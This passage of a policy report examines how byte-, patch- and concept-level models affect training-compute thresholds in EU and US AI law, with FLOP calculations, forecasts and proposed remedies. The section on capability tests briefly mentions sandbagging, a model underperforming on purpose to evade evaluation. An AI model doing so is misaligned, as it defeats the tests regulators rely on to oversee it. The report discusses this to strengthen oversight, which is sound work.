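The footnote almost certainly misstates a condition from Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites in the next footnote. They compared one twelfth of the context length with the model's *width*, the length of the vectors that pass between its layers. Width is the right comparison because, as derived earlier, attention adds a fraction n/(12d) to the rest of the compute, where n is the context length and d is the width. The total number of parameters doesn't appear in this fraction because adding layers increases attention compute and the rest by the same factor.

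Nearly every language model passes the Commission's version of the test, because even small experimental models have tens of millions of parameters, while one twelfth of a million-token context is only about 83,000. For a large model, the mistake makes little difference. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, with only about 5% of training on sequences of 131,000. Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for this model from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%.

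The result can differ for a small model with a long context. A byte-level model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 has 302 million parameters, almost none of them in vocabulary tables. If it trains on 36 trillion bytes, 6PD gives 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the 10²³ line for general-purpose models. The table adds the compute for attention, assuming that every training sequence fills the context and that each byte can attend to all earlier ones.

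| Context (bytes) | One twelfth of context | Attention compared with 6PD | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 171 | 17% | 7.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 8,192 | 683 | 67% | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 32,768 | 2,731 | 267% | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 131,072 | 10,923 | 1,067% | 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

By the footnote's test, the developer could use 6PD in all four cases, because 302 million is far larger than every number in the second column. By the test of Kaplan and colleagues, the width of 1,024 is too small in the last two cases. The total passes 10²³ FLOP at a context of about 6,600 bytes, which is only about 1,400 Llama 3 tokens of English. Byte-level models need longer contexts than token models to cover the same text, so this error is more likely to affect them.

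Correcting "parameters" to "width" would fix most of the problem, but how "significantly" is read would still matter. Attention doubles the compute when the width is one twelfth of the context length. To keep the shortcut within the Commission's 30% margin, n/(12d) has to be below 0.3, so the width must exceed the context length divided by 3.6. That is about 2,300 for a context of 8,192 units and 36,400 for one of 131,072.

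The definition of P has a smaller inconsistency. The main text defines it as the total number of parameters, but the footnote describes 6PD as the compute excluding embeddings, as in Kaplan and colleagues' work. For a model with a few hundred million parameters and a large vocabulary, the two definitions can give values of 6PD that differ by nearly a factor of two.

### A hypothetical model near 10²⁵ FLOP

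Suppose a developer trains a concept model on 10 trillion tokens. Its encoder and decoder have 60 billion parameters and run once per token. Its main network has 240 billion parameters and runs once per concept, with an average of R = 4 tokens per concept. Every parameter is active whenever its module runs, so a reader could easily take this for one of the dense transformers to which the shortcut applies. With all the parameters,

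6PD = 6 × 300 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Counting each module at its own rate gives

6 × 60 billion × 10 trillion + 6 × 240 billion × 2.5 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The shortcut gives 1.8 × 10²⁵, well above the systemic-risk threshold, while the more accurate count gives 7.2 × 10²⁴, which is below it. The two figures stay on opposite sides of the threshold even with the 30% margin, since the true value could be no lower than 1.26 × 10²⁵ under the first and no higher than 9.4 × 10²⁴ under the second.

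The rules already allow the developer to use the lower figure, because it follows from the European Commission's general formula. If each training sequence has 8,192 tokens, training takes about 1.2 billion passes of 5.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP each, which again gives 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Hardware records would also expose the error. At 40% utilisation, the run needs about 5 million H100 hours. To perform 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same hours, the chips would have to run at their theoretical peak throughout. Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation at 20% to 60%.

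More generally, if a share s of the parameters is in the main network and attention is negligible, the true compute is 1 − s(1 − 1/R) times the shortcut's figure. The shortcut stays within the 30% margin only if s(1 − 1/R) is at most 0.3. At R = 4, the main network can therefore hold at most 40% of the parameters. NCP-ArchPreview meets this condition at 18%, but the hypothetical model, at 80%, does not.

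The lower figure is not automatically safe either. The next table varies one assumption at a time.

| Count | Training compute | Compared with 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD, with D in tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| 6PD, with D in concepts | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Each module separately, R = 4 | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Realised R of 3.15 | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Realised R of 1.9 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Above |
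| R = 4, with attention over 131,072 tokens throughout | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| R = 4, with private synthetic data | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The attention row assumes widths of 8,192 for the encoder and decoder and 16,384 for the main network. The last row assumes that 1.5 trillion of the training tokens are the best tenth of a model's output, and that this model takes the same compute to run.

The two values of realised R come from the drift that Qu and colleagues measured in much smaller models with a target of 4. The hypothetical model crosses the threshold if its average falls below 2.25 tokens per concept. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues expect developers of ordinary models to know this one to three weeks before the main training run starts, but a developer whose model learns its own boundaries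 might find out only partway through the run.

The same estimate can determine who is responsible for a modified model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the hypothetical model, a third is 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the accurate count and 6 × 10²⁴ by the shortcut. A company that used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore normally take on those duties under the accurate count but not under the shortcut. If a company cannot estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

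### Definitions in American law

American thresholds also count operations but are set higher. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The law contains no formula, error margin or explicit rule on synthetic data.

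According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, so it can apply before the model is finished. Developers therefore need to estimate training compute in advance, as in Europe. Most of the obligations apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model if its training reached 10²⁶ operations and its compute cost exceeded $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model if their own compute cost exceeded $5 million. A small distilled model could therefore be covered because of its parent, whereas the European Commission doesn't count the compute that trained the parent. Later amendments modelled the act on California's law, which has neither a cost test nor a distillation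 clause.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the pattern for these definitions. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. It also covered computing clusters. According to Ansari, the main conditions were a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast internal networking. A cluster with that capacity, running at full speed, would take less than 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

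| Rule | Threshold | Operations counted | Main further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Floating-point | Generates language, or images or video from text |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Floating-point | General-purpose model |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point | Foundation model |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ | Any computational operations | Compute cost above $100 million |
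| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point | None for the main reporting line |
| US order of 2023, biology (revoked) | 10²³ | Integer or floating-point | Mainly biological sequence data |

The word "integer" could matter for designs that replace most floating-point arithmetic. BitNet, for example, restricts its weights to a few values so that additions can replace multiplications. The American definitions clearly count integer operations. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, and counting those equally at every precision does not settle whether integer operations count.

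Erben and colleagues suggest that the multiplier for BitNet could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16. But they derive this from energy use (0.20 picojoules for an addition and a one-bit multiplication, compared with 7.66 for an ordinary addition and multiplication), not from the number of operations. Replacing a multiplication and an addition with a single addition only halves the count. If all operations count equally, as both they and the Commission recommend, the multiplier should be at least about 3.

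### The lower line for biological data

The 2023 order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold of 10²⁶. Evo 2, the DNA model described earlier, used about 22 times the biological threshold, and the protein model ESM 3 used about 11 times. Both used far less compute than the general threshold.

The order did not define "primarily", and whether a model's training data is primarily biological can depend on the input unit. Suppose a model trains on 6 trillion DNA letters, each one token, and 4 trillion text tokens of four bytes each. Biological data makes up 60% of the tokens. It makes up 27% of the bytes if each letter takes one byte, but only 9% if four letters share a byte. Its share of training compute would be about 60% if the whole network runs once per token. Compute is probably the most consistent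 basis, since the threshold is set in operations.

Neither the EU nor California has an equivalent threshold. A model that produces only DNA sequences cannot generate language or images, so it does not meet the European Commission's test for a general-purpose model, however much training compute it uses. The Commission treats a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP the same way. California's definition requires a broad data set and a wide range of tasks, which probably excludes specialised biological models too.

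### What changed in 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules tied to the European thresholds on 2 August 2026, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

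The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes this regulation as a response to problems such as missing technical standards. The amendment appears to have left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. The 10²³ threshold is in the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can change it by revising them, but its website still offered the July 2025 text in May 2026.

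Harmonised standards could eventually settle how to count compute for unusual architectures, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. California's Department of Technology must review the state's law every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The department may advise the legislature to change which developers the law covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

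## What changing units do to compute thresholds, and the proposed remedies

Changing the input unit can cause two problems for a compute threshold. A poor compute estimate can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, and a more efficient design can let a more capable model stay below it. Careful counting removes most of the estimation error. The efficiency gains from new units are harder to deal with, but they are small compared with ordinary algorithmic progress and the effect of extra inference compute, so regulators would face nearly the same difficulty if every developer kept using tokens.

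### Wrong counts and shifts in efficiency

In the previous section, the shortcut put the hypothetical concept model at 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while counting each module separately gave 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The difference is a measurement error and is unrelated to the model's capability.

Counting compute exactly does not correct for differences in efficiency between input units. Suppose a developer trains a token model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At the largest compute budget that Limisiewicz and colleagues tested, a BLT model with 1-byte patches needed 2.6 times as much compute as a token model to reach the same loss. If that ratio held at this scale, a byte-level model would need 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to predict text equally well, and the EU would presume that only the byte-level model poses systemic risk.

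The penalty shrank as compute grew, so it may not persist at larger scales. If the trend continued to 10²⁵ FLOP, the byte-level model would need about half as much compute as the token model. Judging whether the threshold is too strict or too lenient for this design therefore requires extrapolating across nearly four orders of magnitude.

Correcting a measurement error can also reveal a shift in efficiency. The accurate count puts the concept model below 10²⁵ FLOP. If its compute multiplier were 1.74, as in NCP-ArchPreview's small experiments, it would perform like an ordinary model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. With the later figure of at most 1.18, it would perform like one trained with 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP or less. The law would treat the model the same way in both cases.

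### How much of the drift comes from input units

A fixed compute threshold captures different models over time, partly because developers learn to do more with the same compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The estimate covers models up to 2023, so the current rate could be different.

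*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. It also cites estimates that changes made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute developers could save with several techniques that could keep a model below a threshold. These include training a new model with help from an old one (reuse), enlarging a trained model instead of starting again (expansion), and using more compute when the model answers questions.

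| Change | Equivalent factor in training compute |
|---|---|
| New input unit, best-controlled tests | usually below 1.2 |
| New input unit, highest published multipliers | about 2 |
| Model expansion | 1.25 to 4.2 |
| Algorithmic progress | about 2.8 a year |
| Improvements after the main training run | up to 5 to 20 |
| Reuse of an existing model | up to 10 |
| 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute | about 100 |

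These factors overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. For example, a better input unit is itself a form of algorithmic progress. The table leaves out growth in training compute because that growth puts more models above the threshold but doesn't change what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do.

At 2.8 times a year, three years of algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 23. On a logarithmic scale, a new input unit with an efficiency multiplier of 1.2 would account for 6% of that reduction, and one with a multiplier of 2 would account for 22%. Input units are therefore probably a small part of threshold drift, though they can be a much larger part of measurement error. The shortcut overstates the concept model's compute by a factor of 2.5, which is more than any of these efficiency gains.

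Inference compute matters far more. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. It also finds that no existing threshold regime attaches obligations to inference. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), however, gains from extra inference can level off, and a model at GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times as much inference compute.

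### The forecast of 165 models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They assumed that total compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models. They divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

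| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The early counts fit the forecast well. Epoch AI's database had 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2024, against a forecast of 23. In April 2025 there were about 30, including 2 above 10²⁶. Interpolating between the forecast medians for 2024 and 2025 gives almost exactly those numbers. But this is a weak test, because it covers only four months and the forecasters had set their largest model for 2024 to match the real one.

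Pistillo and Villalobos counted only around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in an Epoch AI database on 30 December 2024. Kumar and Manning note that such data lag behind releases by some months, so a fair test of the 2026 forecast will have to wait until well into 2027. Many of the compute figures are also estimates by outsiders, because developers of commercial models seldom disclose them.

The forecast's medians imply that 53 models will lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026. If these are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 4 are within a factor of 1.2 of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 16 are within a factor of 2. If every developer switched to a unit with a multiplier of 1.2 and kept performance the same, about 4 models would drop below the threshold. In practice, developers would probably use much of the compute saved to train better models, so fewer models would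 drop below it.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators need a test they can apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Training compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can help verify it. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly exempts small developers.

One proposal would use the threshold only to decide which models need notification, evaluation and risk assessment. The results would then inform which safeguards a developer must keep. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can also try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The developer of an inefficient byte-level model that exceeds the threshold therefore has a remedy, though using it is still a burden. An efficient model that stays below the threshold is the more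 serious failure, because it is never flagged for evaluation.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that current thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk changes quickly, researchers are bad at predicting new abilities, and no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Hooker also argues that existing rules define FLOP too loosely, which leaves loopholes. The European Commission's later guidelines address part of this problem, but the error in their footnote on context length suggests that Hooker's concern about details was justified.

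Hooker's evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller because Llama 3 8B trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. It used roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10²⁴. This still supports Hooker's view that compute is an unreliable guide to capability across developers. But both models are below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the example doesn't show that the threshold misses the most capable models.

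Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker gives too little attention to what a threshold is for. An initial filter can be useful even if it ranks some models wrongly, and they expect algorithmic progress to weaken it gradually. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a similar argument on the grounds that, up to GPT-4, the leading language models were consistently those trained with the most compute. This defence works reasonably well for new input units, whose multipliers are small, but less well for inference, where a developer or user can add a large amount of compute after the filter is applied.

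Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) object in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that compute thresholds ignore data. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a test of outlining objects in images, while PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. The paper argues that a small model with the right data can match a larger one in a narrow and possibly dangerous area.

The example is convincing about specialised models, but thresholds for general-purpose models are not meant to catch those. Heim and Koessler would leave some of the low-compute risks to other rules. Regulating by data set size would also bring back the problem of input units. Gupta and colleagues criticise policies that refer to "large" amounts of data without saying how much, but any number would need a unit, and a count in tokens would depend on the tokenizer.

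A further objection, from Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, is that a threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute. That is true, but they already have a strong reason because compute is expensive. The extra incentive would matter most for a developer just above the threshold, which might adopt longer units mainly to get below it.

### Reporting bytes and counting each module

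Hooker and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, both ask for clearer rules on measuring FLOP. For models with several input units, a clear rule would require developers to report the following:

- the parameters in each module, including any helper models
- the number of units each module actually processed
- the context length of each module, in its own units
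- the amount of training text in bytes
- the chips used and for how many hours

The European Commission's general formula already allows a count based on these figures, but its simpler approximation does not require them. The count treats all input units alike because it adds up arithmetic operations. Bytes should be a supplementary figure that lets a regulator compare data across tokenizers. They are a poor basis for a threshold because byte counts differ between languages and mean little for images or DNA.

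A developer could still cheat by reporting the target number of tokens per concept instead of the realised number, or by leaving out a compute-heavy helper model. The chip hours provide a check, unless the developer derived its utilisation from the same wrong count. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. Dedicated meters on chips would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely.

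Better reporting would fix most of the measurement error at little cost. It would do nothing about efficiency.

### Thresholds in effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same performance without later improvements in algorithms. If C is the actual training compute and m is the compute multiplier relative to a reference design, then

effective compute = m × C

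An early draft of California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came close to using this measure. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10²⁶ operations. The final bill dropped that test.

Effective compute would be neutral between input units if the performance measure were neutral, but loss per token is not, and bits per byte also has problems. In the fits by Marathe and colleagues, the byte model's multiplier at 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP was 2.9 when measured by loss but only about 0.16 when measured by accuracy. If those values held for a byte-level model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, its effective compute would be 2.9 × 10²⁵ by loss and 1.6 × 10²⁴ by accuracy, an 18-fold difference.

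Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now. Researchers have not agreed on which performance measure to use or when to apply it. A developer could game the measure by choosing favourable benchmarks or by making its model underperform. A regulator would also need confidential information about training methods, and could not know the result before the model exists. This advice seems right, since even the experiments on input units give several multipliers for one design.

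Pistillo and Villalobos propose a more limited remedy, in which regulators keep counting operations but correct for particular techniques. They suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model, and of 20% to 76% when it expands one. They also propose that US rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

These corrections could apply to a byte-level model built from a token model's weights, but there is no reliable correction for the input unit. For BLT with 4-byte patches, the measurements so far are consistent with anything from no compute saving to a 2.3-fold saving at 10²⁵ FLOP, so a fixed correction could easily be less accurate than none.

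Other proposals would include inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating capability with a weighted sum:

w₁ · log(training compute) + w₂ · log(inference compute)

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can make up for 100 times less training compute, which implies that w₂ is between 0.67 and 1 times w₁. Their figures for mathematics and coding imply a ratio of 0.5 to 0.8, so one pair of weights would not suit every task.

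Regulators would also have to define inference compute. A limit per token or per step would favour some units over others, because a model that produces four tokens per step does more work in each step but takes fewer steps. A limit on total operations per task would be more neutral. But *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* objects that a model's legal status would then depend on how people use it. A user could also split one task into several smaller ones to stay under the limit.

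### Revising the threshold or tying it to the frontier

Most regimes plan to revise their thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends that governments be able to change the metric as well as the threshold value. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold as algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

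It is unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler explain that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, so that it keeps covering the same capabilities. But progress also lets more small developers reach any given capability, which is a reason to raise the threshold to limit the burden on them. A better understanding of the risks could justify either change.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months ago. If the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, keeping the threshold at constant performance would have meant lowering it from 10²⁵ to about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4 a year, keeping the threshold at a constant fraction of it would have meant raising it to about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These two figures differ by a factor of nearly 300, which is much larger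 than a multiplier of 1.2 or even 2 from a new input unit.

Some proposals allow changes in only one direction or make them slow. The version of the FRONTIER Act summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (July 2026) lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising the threshold can reduce the number of models covered, but it cannot account for efficiency gains that let developers train equally capable models with less compute. A bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

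A threshold could instead move automatically. Hooker suggests setting it at a percentile of the models released each year. Kumar and Manning examine thresholds tied to the largest training run so far. They expect a threshold set at a tenth of that run's compute to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

Revising the threshold treats all input units alike, provided that the compute counts are accurate. But if the threshold updates automatically, one developer's measurement error would change it for everyone. For example, if the threshold were tied to the largest model, and that model were a concept model whose developer overstated its compute 2.5-fold, the threshold for all other models would rise 2.5-fold. Developers could also change the threshold deliberately. If it were tied to the frontier, one very large training run would exempt smaller competitors. If it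 were set at a percentile, a company could shift it by releasing many small models.

### Capability tests and designation

Capability tests directly measure what a model can do. Heim and Koessler would use them after the compute filter, because they provide more information about risk but are expensive and come too late to guide oversight before training. The tests mostly don't favor one input unit over another if evaluators score finished work, such as a working program.

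Byte-level models do much better at spelling, so a test that relies on manipulating letters would favour them. Limiting answers to a set number of tokens would let a model with longer tokens write more. Setting the limit in bytes, time or cost would be fairer.

Gaming is a more serious weakness. Developers can choose which tests to run, train models to do badly on known tests, or fail to draw out a model's full abilities. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Having outsiders choose and run the tests would reduce the first two problems, but proving that a model lacks an ability is very hard.

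The European Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities, number of users, training compute and other criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. It could therefore designate an efficient patch model that falls below the threshold. A developer could not avoid designation just by using less compute, but it could withhold information or dispute the decision.

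Designation is neutral between input units only if the evidence for it is. The annex lists the number of parameters and the size of the data set, which it suggests could be measured in tokens. By that measure, a byte-level model would appear to have over four times as much English data as a Llama 3-style model trained on the same text. Capabilities and user numbers would be better grounds for designation.

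Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that, even without a formal threshold, courts and regulators could use training compute as a proxy for risk under existing law. Accurate compute counts would therefore remain useful if governments moved to designation.

### Revenue, spending and the bills in Congress

Several American rules, including California's, also consider the size of the developer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has two higher tiers based on revenue and on AI development spending over three years:

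| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A June 2026 federal draft would add a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer itself, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Revenue and spending do not depend on input units. A more efficient unit might reduce the cost of one training run, but a developer that spends billions would still be far above the lower tier. Developers could avoid these rules mainly by moving spending to partners or by separating the company that trains a model from the one that earns the revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together, which makes such a separation harder to use. A small company with a very capable model would fall outside the higher tiers without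 any restructuring.

These tests usually supplement a compute threshold instead of replacing it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers a developer only if it has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that spent $10 billion but trained nothing above 9 × 10²⁵ operations would not be covered, so an error in counting concepts or patches could still determine whether the law applies.

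By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major frontier AI bills, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's threshold could remain in force alongside any federal one.

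The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and relies on independent evaluators. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors announced their plan on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and the bill was still a discussion draft in early December. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

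The level of the threshold is still in dispute, as reactions to a draft bill from Anthropic show. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in October that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 gives some support to this concern, though many of those models will come from the same few companies. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

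The SAFE AI Act would go beyond a threshold for individual models by letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop frontier models. If the center set such a limit in training tokens, a developer could train on more text by switching to longer tokens, a problem that a limit in operations would avoid.
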